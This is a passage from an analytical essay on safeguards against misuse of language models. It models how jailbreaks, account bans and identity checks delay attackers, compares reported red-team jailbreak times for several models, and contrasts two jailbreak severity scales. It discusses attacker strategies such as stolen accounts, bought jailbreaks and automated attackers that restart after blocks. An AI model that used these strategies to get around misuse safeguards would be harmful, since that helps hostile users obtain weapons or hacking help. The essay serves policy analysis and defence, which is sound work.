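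Even a novice can use money to save time. At the prices given earlier, $30,000 would pay for phone verifications for many new accounts, and it might also buy a jailbreak from someone more skilled. The imaginary developer tries to prevent such sales by buying jailbreaks on the black market itself when they become cheap enough for a novice. A seller could sell to the developer and still sell to others, but only until the developer patched the jailbreak.

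The model works best for slow projects. It counts only attempts on which a novice spends more than two weeks, and assumes that nobody succeeds faster. Suppose an attacker needs only five answers, with the same delays per request as before. Without safeguards, he needs one day. Jailbreaking adds two and a half days and bans add one and a half on average, for a total of five. The safeguards still multiply his time by five, but only about 8% of attackers would give up during the extra four days. In the earlier example, with 100 answers, the safeguards added 80 days, and about 80% of those who would otherwise have finished gave up. The GTG-1002 group broke into systems within hours, so a model built around weeks of work is of little use for assessing such attacks. Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms as an open question, and accept that their argument is difficult to make where a few requests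 are enough.

They also assume that attempts are independent. Links between attackers wouldn't by themselves change the expected number of successes, but they can make *E*(*r*) wrong. If each tester looks for a jailbreak alone while attackers share theirs, the test overstates the delay. Clymer and colleagues try to correct for this by running the test throughout the deployment and letting testers search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, with the same resources as a novice. That covers jailbreaks on public forums, but not those shared within a group that testers can't join. In the example, a jailbreak that spread through such a group would raise extra successes among its members from eight to 61 per 1,000.

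The imaginary developer allows itself a month to respond once it sees risk rising towards the threshold. Clymer and colleagues test this by simulating a sudden failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a month is soon enough. They call the month arbitrary, and it would be too long in the worked example above, where someone with a shared jailbreak has all 100 answers after 20 days. The month also starts only when the developer notices the problem. A developer can act much faster if it is willing to withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours of the government's order in June 2026.

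The model may also understate the usefulness of KYC, because it assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. A KYC check that makes accounts harder to replace increases that time, but it may also deter people who don't want their names in a log. The ban evaluation doesn't measure this deterrence. A developer could account for it by lowering *a*, the number of attempts, if it had evidence of how many people the check put off. Reports to the police could also deter people.

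Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and recommend choosing values that overstate the risk. They call their model a toy with very uncertain inputs. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one possible approach that developers will have to adapt. The method's main advantage is that developers must state how much time they think an attacker loses to a ban, so others can challenge the estimate.

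### What Anthropic counted in 2025

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published in the same month as the example safety case, defends the safeguards on a real model that Anthropic thought might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic identified the most likely ways of misusing the model and argued that it had put significant obstacles in their way. It didn't calculate the risk, because it believes this can't yet be done with confidence.

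The report uses "access controls" in an unusual sense, to mean how Anthropic vets customers who need an exemption from the classifiers for legitimate work. Anthropic doesn't count any delay from bans or identity checks on ordinary customers. Its case depends mainly on jailbreaks being hard to find and quick to fix.

Anthropic cites its public contest as evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find. It estimates that the four participants who answered all eight questions took at least 33 hours each and averaged 50. Another 335 got past the classifiers on the first question but did not finish all eight. Anthropic expected the released model's classifiers to be smaller than the contest's and to raise fewer false alarms, so the released system could have been easier to beat.

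Anthropic also tested how quickly it could fix a jailbreak. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. In a test on about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, training on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. False alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

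From this, Anthropic expects that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak will be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In the safety case, this limited availability slows an attacker much as time penalties do. If the novice in the worked example could get answers only on those days, and still used five a day, his 20 days would become 100 to 200. But if he could ask all 100 questions on the first day the jailbreak worked and follow the answers later, he would need the jailbreak for only that day.

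Anthropic thinks a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because he would have to ask for more advice as problems came up. It admits that someone might quickly get a useful plan and carry it out without further help, and that its protection is weaker if a small amount of guidance is enough. Ordinary account controls would add little in that case, since an attacker with a working jailbreak could send 100 requests before many providers had finished reviewing his account.

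Anthropic considers six other ways a novice might get sustained help and thinks each is less likely. For example, he might find a private jailbreak himself, but Anthropic argues that he would have to do so well before other searchers. He might also buy one, but Anthropic argues that the seller would have to keep it from everyone who might report it. Anthropic was offering up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours. A novice with just under $30,000 could barely outbid that, but several buyers together easily could.

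Two of the other ways involve stolen model weights, and another involves harmless-looking questions that add up to something dangerous. In the remaining one, which is the most relevant to access controls, an attacker might pose as a trusted customer or steal the API key of a customer who is exempt from the classifiers. The attacker would then not have to find a way past the classifiers or wait for a public jailbreak. Anthropic relies on vetting these customers, setting security requirements for them and monitoring their usage. It also pays outside companies to watch for leaked keys, especially those of exempt organisations. Access control is the main defence for these accounts, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how long it would take to steal a key or how soon anyone would notice.

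Someone with a working jailbreak may still get worse answers than from an unprotected model. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to obtain a virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a protected model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The people with the jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet, while those with the unprotected model did significantly better. The study was small and tested only one jailbreak, so it is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general. AISI's later automated attack recovered much of the detail that Anthropic's classifiers were meant to block.

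Leaving out bans makes the assessment more cautious. Anthropic doesn't count bans as reducing risk, so attackers who use stolen accounts to get around them don't undermine its estimate. But the omission also means that readers can't tell from the report whether a stricter identity check would be worth the trouble it causes honest customers.

### What the 2026 red-team times measure

By 2026, developers' reports on new models often included the time that outside experts needed to jailbreak them. If the testers didn't have to worry about losing their accounts, these times are only part of *E*(*r*).

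According to OpenAI, AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request the company had supplied, including in long sessions where the model used tools. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version blocked the attack.

The results for Fable 5 are less clear-cut. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, quotes AISI's summary. Within a few hours of getting access, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several harmful steps in a row with its tools, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish long tasks.

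Others have described this result differently. CNAS writes that AISI extended the jailbreak to longer tool-using work within days, but omits that it worked only some of the time. Anthropic said in June that testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of red-teaming. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal only if it unblocks most or all hacking tasks. But read separately, they could give very different impressions of how well the safeguards had held up.

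| Model and tester | Reported time | Result | Exempt from bans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, AISI | Six hours of expert work | Universal jailbreak, including for long tool-using sessions | Not stated |
| Fable 5, AISI | A few hours after getting access | Answers to single questions | Not stated |
| Fable 5, AISI | About two more days | Sometimes several harmful steps, but no reliable completion of long tasks | Not stated |
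| Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's, Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working attack on one Firefox flaw | Not stated |

AISI warns against concluding from the table that Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.5. Its Fable 5 results were interim, it was still adapting its methods to long tool-using tasks, and it says the time it took does not measure how robust the safeguards are compared with others. The times may also measure different things, since the GPT-5.5 figure is hours of work and the first Fable 5 figure is time since the testers got access.

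AISI said that both companies had exempted its accounts when it tested its automated attack on their 2025 defences. Neither company says whether it did the same for the tests in the table. OpenAI describes its account controls separately from AISI's test. It probably exempted AISI's accounts, because a ban would have interrupted a test that OpenAI wanted, but this is a guess.

An exemption could make a large difference. The expert in the earlier example, working by hand, lost an account every 15 minutes. At that rate, six hours of testing would use 24 accounts. If replacing each one took three days, the delay would be 72 days. With stolen accounts at 0.2 days each, it would be about five days. The same six-hour result could therefore describe a safeguard that delays an attacker by less than a week or by more than two months.

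Testers can also face obstacles that attackers don't, so the time they take to find a jailbreak can overstate the time an attacker would need. In the public bug bounty before Fable 5's launch, participants made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards and found only two jailbreaks, each for a single task. But they had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A private competition on Fable 5 drew only 2,000 submissions, partly because Anthropic required participants to verify their identities. An attacker with a stolen API key would not have faced these restrictions.

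Anthropic's internal tests had the opposite problem, because the attacker in them couldn't lose its account. Anthropic built this automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards, and let it undo its last steps or start again whenever the classifiers blocked it. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. A real attacker can also start a new conversation after a block, but the flag stays on his account, so he risks losing the account if he keeps trying.

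The time needed to jailbreak a model also varies by subject and by model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team says that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for certain biology requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, although the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. Progress has been uneven. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI reported that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours.

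Developers could make these times much more useful by following the procedure in the example safety case. Testers would keep their accounts, and the developer would publish how many hours they worked and how many bans they would have received. Others could then calculate the total delay for an honest account, a false one or a stolen one. The developer would also need to say what kind of account the testers had, since a customer with looser safeguards may not need a jailbreak for the same request.

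### Severity scales

An assessment before release covers the jailbreaks that testers can find in time. After release, the developer has to decide how seriously to take each new one. The dispute over Fable 5 showed that companies and governments had no common way to decide this, and two proposals for one appeared within weeks.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (findings of no practical importance) to CJS-4 (critical findings). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four factors and add up the scores. CNAS also proposes four factors, for the American government to use, but gives no formula for combining them. The table matches the two sets of factors as closely as possible.

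| Question | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help it unblocks? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| For how many different tasks does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it work in long sessions as well as for single questions? | No separate factor | Depth |
| How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate factor |
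| How easily can other people get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| What account or permission does it require? | No separate factor | No separate factor |

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools that attackers already have. In its example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would presumably also score zero for capability gain, if Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report.

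Anthropic's discoverability score measures how easily an attacker can learn a jailbreak technique. According to SecurityBrief UK, assessors consider whether the technique is already public, whether ordinary red-teaming would find it, or whether it takes specialist work and remains confidential. The score does not include how easily the attacker can get the right account.

Suppose three jailbreaks get a model to give the same help with hacking and are equally well known. The first works from any new account and triggers no flags. The second triggers so many flags that the provider bans the account after a few requests. The third works only from verified security teams' accounts, which have looser safeguards.

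An ordinary criminal could use the first jailbreak immediately, but would need a steady supply of accounts for the second and would have to compromise a security team for the third. All three could still get the same score on Anthropic's scale. Assessors might count the effort of replacing accounts under ease of weaponization, though Anthropic defines that factor mainly by how much skill with language models a person needs. CNAS's diffusion factor fits access controls better, because it covers how many people can "obtain or reproduce" a jailbreak, and people without a verified account couldn't reproduce the third one. However, CNAS's own examples are about how widely the technique has spread.

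Anthropic also lets assessors raise the calculated score, for instance if there is no quick fix, but not lower it. A company therefore couldn't downgrade the third jailbreak by arguing that only verified customers can use it. This is a sensible precaution, because a single stolen account could suddenly give someone else the same access.

The access a jailbreak requires still matters for choosing a response. CNAS lists restricting access to verified users as a possible response, between fixing the safeguards and withdrawing the model. That could help a great deal against the first jailbreak. It would do nothing against the third, which already requires a verified account, so the provider would have to look for compromised accounts or tighten the safeguards on all verified accounts. Against the second, bans may slow attackers enough for the provider to test a patch properly before installing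 it.

An assessor could record the type of account and the number of flags per request next to the severity score. The developer could use these to estimate *E*(*r*) for that jailbreak, and update the estimate if stolen accounts became easier to get. The severity score would stay the same because the jailbreak would still unblock the same help.
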